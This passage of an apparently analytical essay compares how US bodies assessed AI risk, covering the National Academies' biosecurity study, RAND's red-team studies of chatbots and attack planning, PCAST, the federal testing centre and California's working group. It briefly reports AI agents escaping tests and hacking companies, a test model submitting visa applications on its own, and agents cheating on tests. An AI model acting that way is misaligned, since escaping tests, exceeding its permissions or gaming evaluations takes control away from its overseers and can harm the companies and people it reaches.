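The National Academies published the committee's full task, which was to assess how AI could increase biological risks, "including risks from generative AI trained on biological data", what dangers might come from using the government's own biological data to train AI, and how AI could reduce the risks. The committee had to focus on threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic. At a public briefing in June 2024, officials from the Defense Department and the White House said they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks.

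The committee interpreted its task as covering AI tools trained on biological data, so it considered general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude only as a possible way of operating those tools. It did not see classified information, and the National Academies state that the report is not a threat assessment. The committee held three public meetings between August and October 2024. Its witnesses included John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who shared that year's Nobel prize in chemistry, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Four committee members worked at companies: Ginkgo Bioworks, Microsoft, Avidity Biosciences and the contractor Tunnell Government Services.

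The committee found that the specialised tools gave some help in causing simple harms on a local scale. No available tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so. Anyone with a design would still have to produce and test it in a laboratory, and AI gave little help with that. A committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian".

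The committee's main proposed safeguard is an "if-then" strategy. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, would watch for new datasets and capabilities, either of which would trigger a further check. For example, if a certain kind of data became available, officials would test whether models had learned something dangerous from it. The National Academies argue that watching data gives early warning because developers need large datasets before they can train such models.

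Most of the other recommendations are for the government to spend more on research into infectious agents, disease surveillance, vaccines and drugs, and large public datasets for training AI in biology. Funding these datasets is in some tension with the committee's view that the lack of good data was one of the main obstacles to dangerous tools. The committee suggested weighing the benefits of new data against possible misuse but did not make that a condition of the funding.

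The procedure explains much of this. The sponsors had asked about benefits as well as risks, the participants were mainly biologists and computer scientists, and the rules favored recommendations that federal agencies could carry out. The participants proposed no legal duties for AI companies, whose best-known products the study did not cover.

The report came out in March 2025, 17 months after the order, which President Trump had by then revoked.

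### Three authors and a family fund

The Academies now also have a quicker procedure for AI. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), published in June 2026, is a "rapid expert consultation". Bliss, England and Vigna are responsible for its content, whereas a consensus study represents the position of the Academies. The Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for the work, so no federal agency helped to word the question. The legal rules on balance and public notice govern committees that work under an agreement with an agency, so on a plain reading they did not apply. Outside experts still had to review the text, as they do for everything the Academies publish.

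The authors expect AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because it cuts the time and skill an attack requires. Later, with enough investment, defenders could use AI to find and repair weaknesses continuously and might gain the advantage. The authors think that restricting access to the most advanced models can give defenders more time, but that security will depend more on building systems that can withstand attack. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes Nadya Bliss saying that security will get less attention than new capabilities unless companies have incentives to provide it.

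Rapid consultations are not supposed to contain policy recommendations. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) promises only "a range of policy and research options". Yet Galvin opens the press release by reporting that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise", which most officials would read as a vague recommendation.

The faster procedure suits AI much better than a 17-month study, and it let the authors consider the most capable models directly. But the result depends almost entirely on the choice of three people. All three have made their careers in computer science or national security research, and one is a former distinguished engineer at Microsoft. Three authors, however careful, cannot provide the balance that the law requires of a full committee.

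### RAND's money and its part in the executive order

RAND began in the 1940s as a research project for the US Air Force. RAND's own researchers write its reports, sometimes with outside colleagues, and other experts review them before publication. RAND does not convene a balanced committee or seek agreement across the institution, so two of its teams can publish opposite conclusions about the same risk.

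Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for "work on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That figure comes from a hostile source, a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sent through the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, so the grants were a small part of its income but probably a large part of its AI risk budget.

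Critics worry about both this funder's beliefs and its donors' investments. Fortune (2023) reported that the funder was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that critics feared the fellows' focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would constrain technology companies now. Most of the funder's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and major early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

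Matheny has his own ties to Open Philanthropy, which gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to a Georgetown University think tank he founded. He later worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Politico reported that month that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order, especially for Section 4, on the safety of powerful models. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, and a spokesperson called this help initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) also quotes spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results.

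Cruz thought it suspicious that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee weeks earlier. But the official made them in public testimony, so anyone could object, and think tanks exist to get governments to adopt their proposals. The private drafts are a better target for criticism, because outsiders could not see what RAND had asked for or compare it with what others had proposed.

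Section 4 also contained the instruction to commission the Academies' study of the biological question. RAND may therefore have helped with that instruction, although nobody has reported who drafted it.

### The House committee's complaint

In December 2023 the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute, about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. The letter did not name the intended recipients, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified RAND as one of them, based on two people with knowledge of the matter. In a footnote to the letter, the committee cited a recent RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND did not respond to Politico's questions about a partnership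 with NIST.

The House Science Committee (2023) had invited Matheny to testify that June, so it was not hostile to RAND in general. Its complaint was partly about procedure, where RAND compares worst with the Academies. Both institutions keep reviewers' comments private, but the Academies publish the names of the reviewers and of the monitors who check the replies.

RAND published early results from its biological study in October 2023. The final version, which came out a month after the committee's letter, found no sign that AI had increased the risk.

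### RAND's two answers

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a red-team exercise in which teams of experts posed as malicious groups and planned a hypothetical attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others could also use a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks*, 2024). If the models helped, the second group should have produced better plans.

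According to RAND's abstract, the existing models "did not measurably change the risk". DailyAI reports that teams with a model produced slightly less viable plans than teams without one, and that no team produced a workable plan.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that the researchers recruited only 15 small groups and argues against treating the findings as conclusive. When every team fails, the researchers can only compare degrees of failure, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. Mouton said that later models might close the knowledge gap that these had not. He and his colleagues wanted future tests to cover more models and more people.

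In 2025 another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey Jr. argued that the models of late 2024 could already give meaningful help. They thought most safety tests underestimated the danger because testers assumed that the work depended on hands-on skill that nobody can put into words. They pointed to people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, and checked whether three models could give accurate guidance. They did not compare people with and without a model, so they did not measure how much the models helped. They asked for better tests but feared it might already be too late for such tests to matter much.

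McKelvey had also been an outside reviewer of the Academies' report. This was not a contradiction, because reviewers do not endorse a report or see its final draft. His role gave the committee access to a critic who took the risk from chatbots very seriously, but he could not have persuaded it to cover them because the review rules tell the committee to stay within its task.

### Two institutions with other questions

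Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which included four members of Congress, to study American biotechnology and national security in general. In its April 2025 report, the commission warned mainly that China was close to dominating the industry and that the United States had about three years to respond. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years and for better biological data, which AI developers could use. It treated AI mainly as a way to speed up research and did not measure whether AI helps attackers. Its conclusions resemble those of the French commission, which was also asked about falling behind.

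Alexander Titus sat on both the commission and the Academies' committee, and Dawn Meyerriecks, another commissioner, reviewed the Academies' draft. Titus signed one report that ranked Chinese competition as the main danger and another that treated it as a side issue, which is hard to explain except by the two bodies' different mandates.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues reviewed published evidence on general-purpose models, which the Academies had left out. They report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In one of the forewords, India's technology minister praised "if-then" commitments, under which companies monitor their own models and promise extra precautions once a model reaches a certain ability. The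 Academies' main safeguard uses the same idea but would have the government do the monitoring.

| | Question | Method | Did AI give measurable help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | Do chatbots help a group plan an attack? | Expert teams with and without a chatbot | No | Larger tests of more models |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Can tools trained on biological data raise or lower the risk? | Committee review of research, public meetings | A little, for small-scale harms | If-then monitoring; more research and data |
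| Biotechnology commission, April 2025 | How can the US stay ahead in biotechnology? | Inquiry by politicians and outside experts | Not measured | At least $15 billion of spending |
| Brent and McKelvey of RAND, 2025 | Do safety tests underestimate the help from chatbots? | Past cases and checks on three models' answers | Not measured, but they argue that it did | Better tests |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | What do researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI? | Review of published evidence | Developers could not rule it out | None recommended |

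The institutions disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Academies could be right that specialised tools gave little help in 2024, and Brent and McKelvey could also be right that chatbots gave more. The glyphosate reviewers reached opposite conclusions about some of the same studies, whereas these institutions mostly examined different systems at different dates. Their mandates account for much of the remaining disagreement.

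### Does the funding explain RAND's findings?

Mouton and colleagues did not find that chatbots made biological attacks easier. They reported this a few months after Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, while politicians were attacking RAND for exaggerating the risk. Open Philanthropy gives money because it thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, so if its money had determined RAND's findings, the study should have reported that chatbots did make attacks easier.

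People close to the funder also publicised the result. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a writer who had shared earlier claims in the movement's monthly newsletter said it seemed important "to boost this negative result".

RAND had the same chief executive and the same funder for its AI work when it published both studies, so neither the executive nor the funder can explain why the second differed from the first, although the 2025 paper fits what the funder might have expected. The newer models, different authors and looser method are better explanations. RAND also let both teams publish, which the Academies would have had difficulty doing under their consensus procedure.

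Funding may still have affected which questions RAND took up. An institute with millions of dollars for research on catastrophic AI risk will study biological attacks before, say, errors in welfare systems. The null result also does not resolve the criticism of the executive order, because RAND staff helped draft rules on dangerous models in autumn 2023, before their colleagues had finished testing whether the models were dangerous. In their defence, the order was mainly about testing and reporting, which is reasonable when nobody knows how large a risk is.

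The Academies do worse on the same test. The Defense Department pays for research on biological defence, and the committee it sponsored recommended more such research. That advice may well be right, and the department is an obvious recipient for it. But the department's interests predict the Academies' recommendations better than Open Philanthropy's interests predict RAND's finding. The Academies' safeguards against influence mainly cover committee members' finances and the final text, and they do much less about the sponsor's role in choosing the question.

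### Novices in a laboratory

The best measurement so far came from outside these institutions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of biology tasks.

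This study provides much stronger evidence than the earlier ones. It had far more subjects, they did practical work instead of writing plans, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start. The results support the Academies' view that laboratory work is a real obstacle, and they count against the strongest version of Brent and McKelvey's argument, that written guidance can largely replace practical skill. They do not settle whether AI helps people who already have training, and the models tested are now about 18 months old.

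Developers have become more cautious over the same period. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

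Hong's trial and Anthropic's caution are compatible because the burden of proof differs. A scientist looks for a measurable effect and reports when there isn't one, while a company deciding whether to add safeguards asks whether it can rule the effect out, which it usually cannot. The company also chooses the tests, employs most of the people who run them and sells the model. An Academies committee with that much at stake would have had to declare a conflict of interest.

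## The White House: presidential advisers and a federal testing centre

The National Academies must publish the names of a committee's members and let the public comment on them, but a president can simply announce his own science advisers. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists of volunteers from outside the federal government, and each president appoints his own members. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he re-established the council. He also kept the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, though his officials have since renamed it twice. Both bodies have therefore worked for two presidents who had very different aims for AI policy.

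### From chief scientists to chief executives

Joe Biden named 30 members to PCAST in September 2021, and two-thirds of them belonged to the National Academies. The council also included people from industry. The minutes of a May 2024 session, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, list William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; Phil Venables, who was in charge of security for Google's cloud business; and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD.

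Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, reports that every president from Clinton to Biden appointed both university researchers and people from large companies to PCAST, and that the company members were mostly research directors or chief technology officers. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives.

In March 2026 he named the first 13 members of his new council:

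- two people from companies that build general-purpose AI models: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google
- five from companies that sell the chips, servers or data-centre capacity that AI needs: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle
- Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
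- the heads of two nuclear power start-ups, Jacob DeWitte of Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems
- David Friedberg, who used to run an agricultural technology company
- one university scientist, the physicist and Nobel laureate John Martinis

Trump appointed both councils, so neither his party nor his general attitude to universities can explain the difference. By the second, AI had become a far bigger business, and he had grown much closer to the people who run it. The choice of co-chairs, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, probably mattered too. Kratsios directs the White House science office, and Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House's "AI and crypto czar". Sacks also presents a podcast with Friedberg.

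Scientific American quotes Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist: "Not a single biologist and only one university researcher on PCAST". It also quotes Laura Greene, a physicist from Biden's council, who praised Martinis and Su as outstanding in science and technology. The council had room for 11 more members, and FedScoop reported in March that the White House expected to name some soon.

The new council, PCAST, was slow to start. Trump ordered its creation on 23 January 2025, according to the Federal Register's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), but took 14 months to name any members. In a letter on her office's website, Rep. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, complained that the council "has not articulated or undertaken any public efforts" to preserve American leadership in science. *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter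 from the American Institute of Physics, reported that PCAST was only then about to hold its first meeting.

### What the two councils have said about risk

Biden's council also wrote little about the dangers of AI. It started a working group on generative AI in May 2023, according to the undated timeline *PCAST: Working Group on Generative AI*. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* for 23 April 2024 record the members discussing whether to approve the resulting report, *Supercharging Research*, which is mostly about how AI could speed up science. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* says the report concentrates on uses of AI and the importance of trustworthy AI technologies. The risks the report discusses come mainly from careless use in research, such as biased or unrepeatable results.

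PCAST, a council full of eminent scientists, advised a president who worried about AI safety, yet it said almost nothing about biological weapons or loss of control. Biden had given those subjects to others. His executive order of October 2023 assigned the biological question to the National Academies, much of the testing work to NIST (the Commerce Department's standards agency), and the question about research to PCAST.

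Trump's first council also fits this explanation. In 2020 it published recommendations for strengthening American leadership in "industries of the future", including AI. Both councils were made up largely of university scientists but wrote about what the White House was interested in.

Trump's current council, PCAST, has not published anything on AI risk, but the White House and the council's co-chairs have described its purpose. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), PCAST would "spearhead American innovation and competitiveness". When Trump named the members, Kratsios wrote that they would look at what new technologies mean for American workers and how the country could keep its lead. Sacks wrote that they would make recommendations so that America "leads—and wins" in AI.

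Sacks had left his post as AI czar by June. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and thought too much regulation could lose it. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that in September, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests, he told an interviewer, "I think this is becoming a panic". Sacks thought developers were responsible for making their products safe.

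Andreessen's firm was also sceptical, as its evidence to the House of Lords showed. The other members have varied opinions, and a chair does not dictate a report. Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report without making it match his own views. But he picked advisers who disagreed with him, and it is not obvious who on this council would argue with Sacks.

### The Super Intelligence Force asks about risk

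The president sounded even less worried than Sacks. In mid-September Trump said the fear that a superintelligent AI might threaten human existence was a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. He said he would not allow a slowdown and promised to form an "AI Force". On 29 September he hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, including the PCAST members Zuckerberg, Huang and Su. That month AI company leaders signed a voluntary safety pact that Trump called "morally binding".

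The administration launched the group in the first weekend of October as the Super Intelligence Force, a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes its purpose as keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests. He thinks companies can regulate themselves effectively, but that safety, security and public trust also need government involvement.

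Four officials lead the task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is building a system through which AI companies will report breaches, hacks and other problems. The other two are Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They warned companies not to delay notifying the government of such incidents.

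On 15 October the task force adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. The leaders also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, covering

1. cybersecurity and critical infrastructure,
2. biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses, and
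3. "model control and accountability".

They did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

Model control is the surprising item, since the president had called the most extreme version of that worry a hoax a month earlier. The best explanation is that AI agents had hacked several companies over the summer. The request came within four weeks of the UN panel's brief on loss of control and the European panel's special meeting. Three very different convenors had turned to the same subject, even though the American one had an industry-friendly council and a sceptical president. An institution's character seems to matter less soon after incidents like the hacks.

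Institutional character may still have affected what the task force left out. Its three areas correspond to three of the four risks that companies must assess under the EU's code of practice, but it omitted the fourth, large-scale manipulation. It also didn't ask about discrimination, jobs or the concentration of power. Intelligence and defence officials would probably have chosen much the same list in any country.

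The report has not appeared. On 4 December it was not on the White House science office's list of releases, though the newest item on that list dated from 29 October. The White House has not said who is writing the report or when it is due. The advisers have until February if the task force is to use the report within its 120 days, and they had not yet met when the task force assigned it to them.

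### Should the industry advise on its own risks?

The Revolving Door Project, a Washington group that tracks corporate influence on government, objected to the council's membership before anyone had asked the council about risk. Its *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) complains that Trump filled the council with billionaires, big technology companies and cryptocurrency interests.

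The request for a risk report makes this objection much stronger. "Accountability" here means holding AI companies accountable, so Zuckerberg and Brin would be helping to recommend how the government should regulate their own companies. Huang, Su and Dell sell the hardware for training large models, so any rule that slowed training would reduce their sales. The European Commission's rule against jobs or contracts with AI providers would bar Zuckerberg and Brin, and probably the heads of the hardware companies too.

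Federal law does ask for advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view, but in practice the president judges the balance.

The defence is that these people know the technology. Huang, for example, probably knows more about where the world's AI chips are going than any professor. *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) also lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the National Academy of Engineering. The Revolving Door Project says the council has "just one scientist", which is a little unfair to Su, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering. But election to an academy honours past work and doesn't make anyone independent. Academy members are also a much smaller share of this council than of Biden's.

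I think the expertise argument supports having people from industry on the council, but not these particular people. Earlier presidents got expertise from the same companies by appointing their chief scientists, who are closer to the research and usually own less of the company. The argument also fails for biosecurity, one of the three subjects the task force asked about, because none of the 13 members is a biologist. A convenor who cared mainly about expertise would have fixed that before commissioning the report, or at least announced which outside biologists would help.

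Supporters can point to a good precedent in the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which Biden's Department of Homeland Security set up in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. About half of its 22 members were company chiefs, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Huang and Su. Anyone who objects to Huang advising Trump on cyberattacks should also have objected to him advising Biden on almost the same subject.

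The precedent does not justify the rest of the membership of Trump's council. The other half of Biden's board included civil rights leaders, elected officials, academics and Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked on social harms for the British taskforce. They could not outvote the executives, but they could raise awkward questions and resign publicly if they got no answer. On Trump's council, that role would fall mainly to Martinis, whose field is quantum computing.

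The companies do not necessarily all want the government to play down the risks. OpenAI asked policymakers this year to strengthen the federal testing centre while the White House was restricting it. Companies that have already spent money on safety may like rules that make their competitors do the same. The members' interests are likely to affect the proposed remedies more than the list of dangers, which the task force had already written.

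### An institute with three names

The testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed inside NIST. Paul Christiano, who had been on the British taskforce's advisory board, became its head of AI safety. The institute said in 2024 that it would work on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It could not compel companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. Late that year it published the results of tests it had run jointly with the British institute on one model from each company.

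In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the federal testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In early October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Other parts of the government changed their vocabulary at about the same time, and AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026) ran the headline "'Super intelligence' replaces AI".

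The centre's name changed more than its testing did. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current remit, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The remit no longer covers individual rights, and Britain similarly dropped bias when it renamed its institute. The American list does not include loss of control, although the centre's research blog has covered the closely related problem of AI agents that cheat on tests.

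The centre also has two new duties, neither of which is a natural fit for a safety tester. It must assess American and foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors in rivals' models, and the state of international competition in AI. It must also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A finding that an American model is dangerous would help any foreign government that wanted to regulate it, so the centre's staff must look for evidence that would make it harder for them to oppose such regulation.

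The centre is also weak as an organisation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, Garance Burke reports in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The British body has had the same chair, Ian Hogarth, since 2023.

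### The order to stop publishing

For a while the Trump administration was happy for the centre to publish. In autumn 2025 the centre released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found weaker and less secure than American ones. At a House hearing with Kratsios in January 2026, a lawmaker praised this as a "strong report" on national security, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

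In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government voluntary access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who now also runs a working group for the Super Intelligence Force, was one of those officials. The Journal expected the centre to keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

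In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The same month Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. Only the companies that chose to take part would know the details, so outside scientists could not read the rules. Several of these companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had been in Washington to review the draft, which let them comment on the rules for testing their own products.

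Officials have since moved the centre closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. The Associated Press story in November, citing two unnamed former officials, says staff had "recently" been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may well be the same arrangement. The centre legally remains part of the Commerce Department.

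Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or bury findings to please the industry. Supporters answered that an office close to the president could gain influence and perhaps a bigger budget. The British institute does benefit from being near Downing Street, but it still publishes its results.

Some secrecy is defensible because a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack or a biological weapon could help an attacker. Officials were worried about this when the order came, because of Anthropic's Mythos model. But the risk justifies cutting sensitive passages from a report, as the institute could do in 2024, rather than ending publication altogether.

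The one exception makes the security argument less convincing. NIST's page for the centre still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported order. Nobody can withdraw an open model such as GLM-5.2, so a public list of its dangerous abilities could do at least as much harm as a similar list for an American model protected by a company's safeguards. The order may have covered only models that companies had submitted for review, which would be an innocent explanation. Either way, the public has recently learned more from the centre about a Chinese company's model than about American ones.

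### Membership and control over publication

Political control over publication explains the centre's silence better than staffing does, though this explanation depends on unnamed sources and the White House has not explained the decision. The staff could still test models after June, and the assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that they could also finish a report. Departures and the lack of a permanent director may well have reduced the amount of work, but a staff shortage would not require anyone to order a pause.

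PCAST is almost the reverse case. Trump changed nearly everything about its membership, while the custom under Biden was for the council to discuss and approve reports in public. The new council has not yet produced a report, so nobody can say what difference its members have made. Because the task force has already named the risks, the members will mostly influence how serious those risks sound and what the council recommends. If they described loss of control as a serious risk and proposed binding duties for Meta and Google, that would be strong evidence that membership matters less than critics think, since they would be arguing against their own interests. A report that recommended more spending on cyber defence and left the rest to companies would be harder to interpret, because an independent panel might conclude the same.

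The two problems could also combine. Kratsios co-chairs PCAST and, according to Reuters, helps to run the testing centre, so the council may be able to use test results that no outsider has seen. EFSA similarly read manufacturers' private studies of glyphosate, but it had career staff with no stake in the product, whereas PCAST includes people from the companies that make the AI systems.

Withholding test results also affects many more panels than a bad choice of members does. Biased members affect one council's report, and other people can publish a better one. The International AI Safety Report relies mainly on published evidence, and the UN panel relies heavily on what companies publish about their own models. If the American centre stops publishing its tests, both will have to rely more on the companies, regardless of who sits on either panel.

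## California's working group on frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom requested an ad hoc panel in September 2024, on the day he vetoed an AI safety bill, which has led people to wonder whether he wanted advice or political cover. The panel finished its report in under nine months, and much of its advice became law three months later. By contrast, Trump's science advisers have not yet written anything about AI risk.

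### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took over 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the bill that later replaced SB 1047, developers would have had to write safety plans before training, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen them. A first offence that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power for training. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile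 AI Bill*.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used for anything risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He said he wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which is roughly what he then asked the scholars to produce.

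### Three scholars and their colleagues

According to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), Newsom asked three people to lead the work:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
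- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley

There is no public sign of a competition or of other candidates. The three then drew on their own institutions for help. Of the 23 authors, 14 are at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom had also talked of working with "industry leaders", but the author list shows no company affiliations.

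On the day of the veto, Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li's AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million and that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047. She had written in the same magazine that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Her company probably had little to lose from SB 1047 directly, since a start-up with $230 million in total would have struggled to spend $100 million on training one model. Her public opposition matters more, because Newsom knew about it when he chose her.

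*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists Li only under Stanford. It doesn't mention World Labs, any author's investments or who paid for the work. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, was also lead author of the article on science-based AI policy that critics faulted for undisclosed company ties. The EU would have published a declaration for every panel member, and it would probably have excluded Li because it bans people who work for AI providers.

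Newsom's administration also had a tie to Nvidia. A month before the veto, he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an agreement to train Californians in AI, and his office still promoted the agreement in the press release for the group's report.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Newsom had said that any law must rest on empirical evidence and science. Bommasani and colleagues counted history, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, and rejected reading his statement as a reason to wait until AI had done serious damage. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm.

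Bommasani and colleagues drew their history mainly from three cases. In the first, the US government built the internet for a small, trusted community without building security into its basic design. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Engineers later fixed individual problems, but the weaknesses in the design remained. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act early, while the basic choices are still open.

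In the second case, tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public campaigns cast doubt on the harm. In the third, ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The lesson from both is that companies should have to disclose what they know and that someone independent should check it.

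Some commenters on the draft found the comparison unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives. The bigger problem is that the choice of cases nearly determines the remedy. When a company knows about a harm and hides it, compulsory disclosure is the obvious remedy. Disclosure is less useful against a danger the company does not understand, and loss of control may be such a danger.

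The group also briefly cited seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation as examples of rules that worked. It did not mention disputes such as the one over glyphosate.

### What the group recommended

Three of the group's eight principles are general advice: weigh benefits against risks, use many kinds of evidence, and act early because early choices are hard to undo. The other five lead to fairly specific measures.

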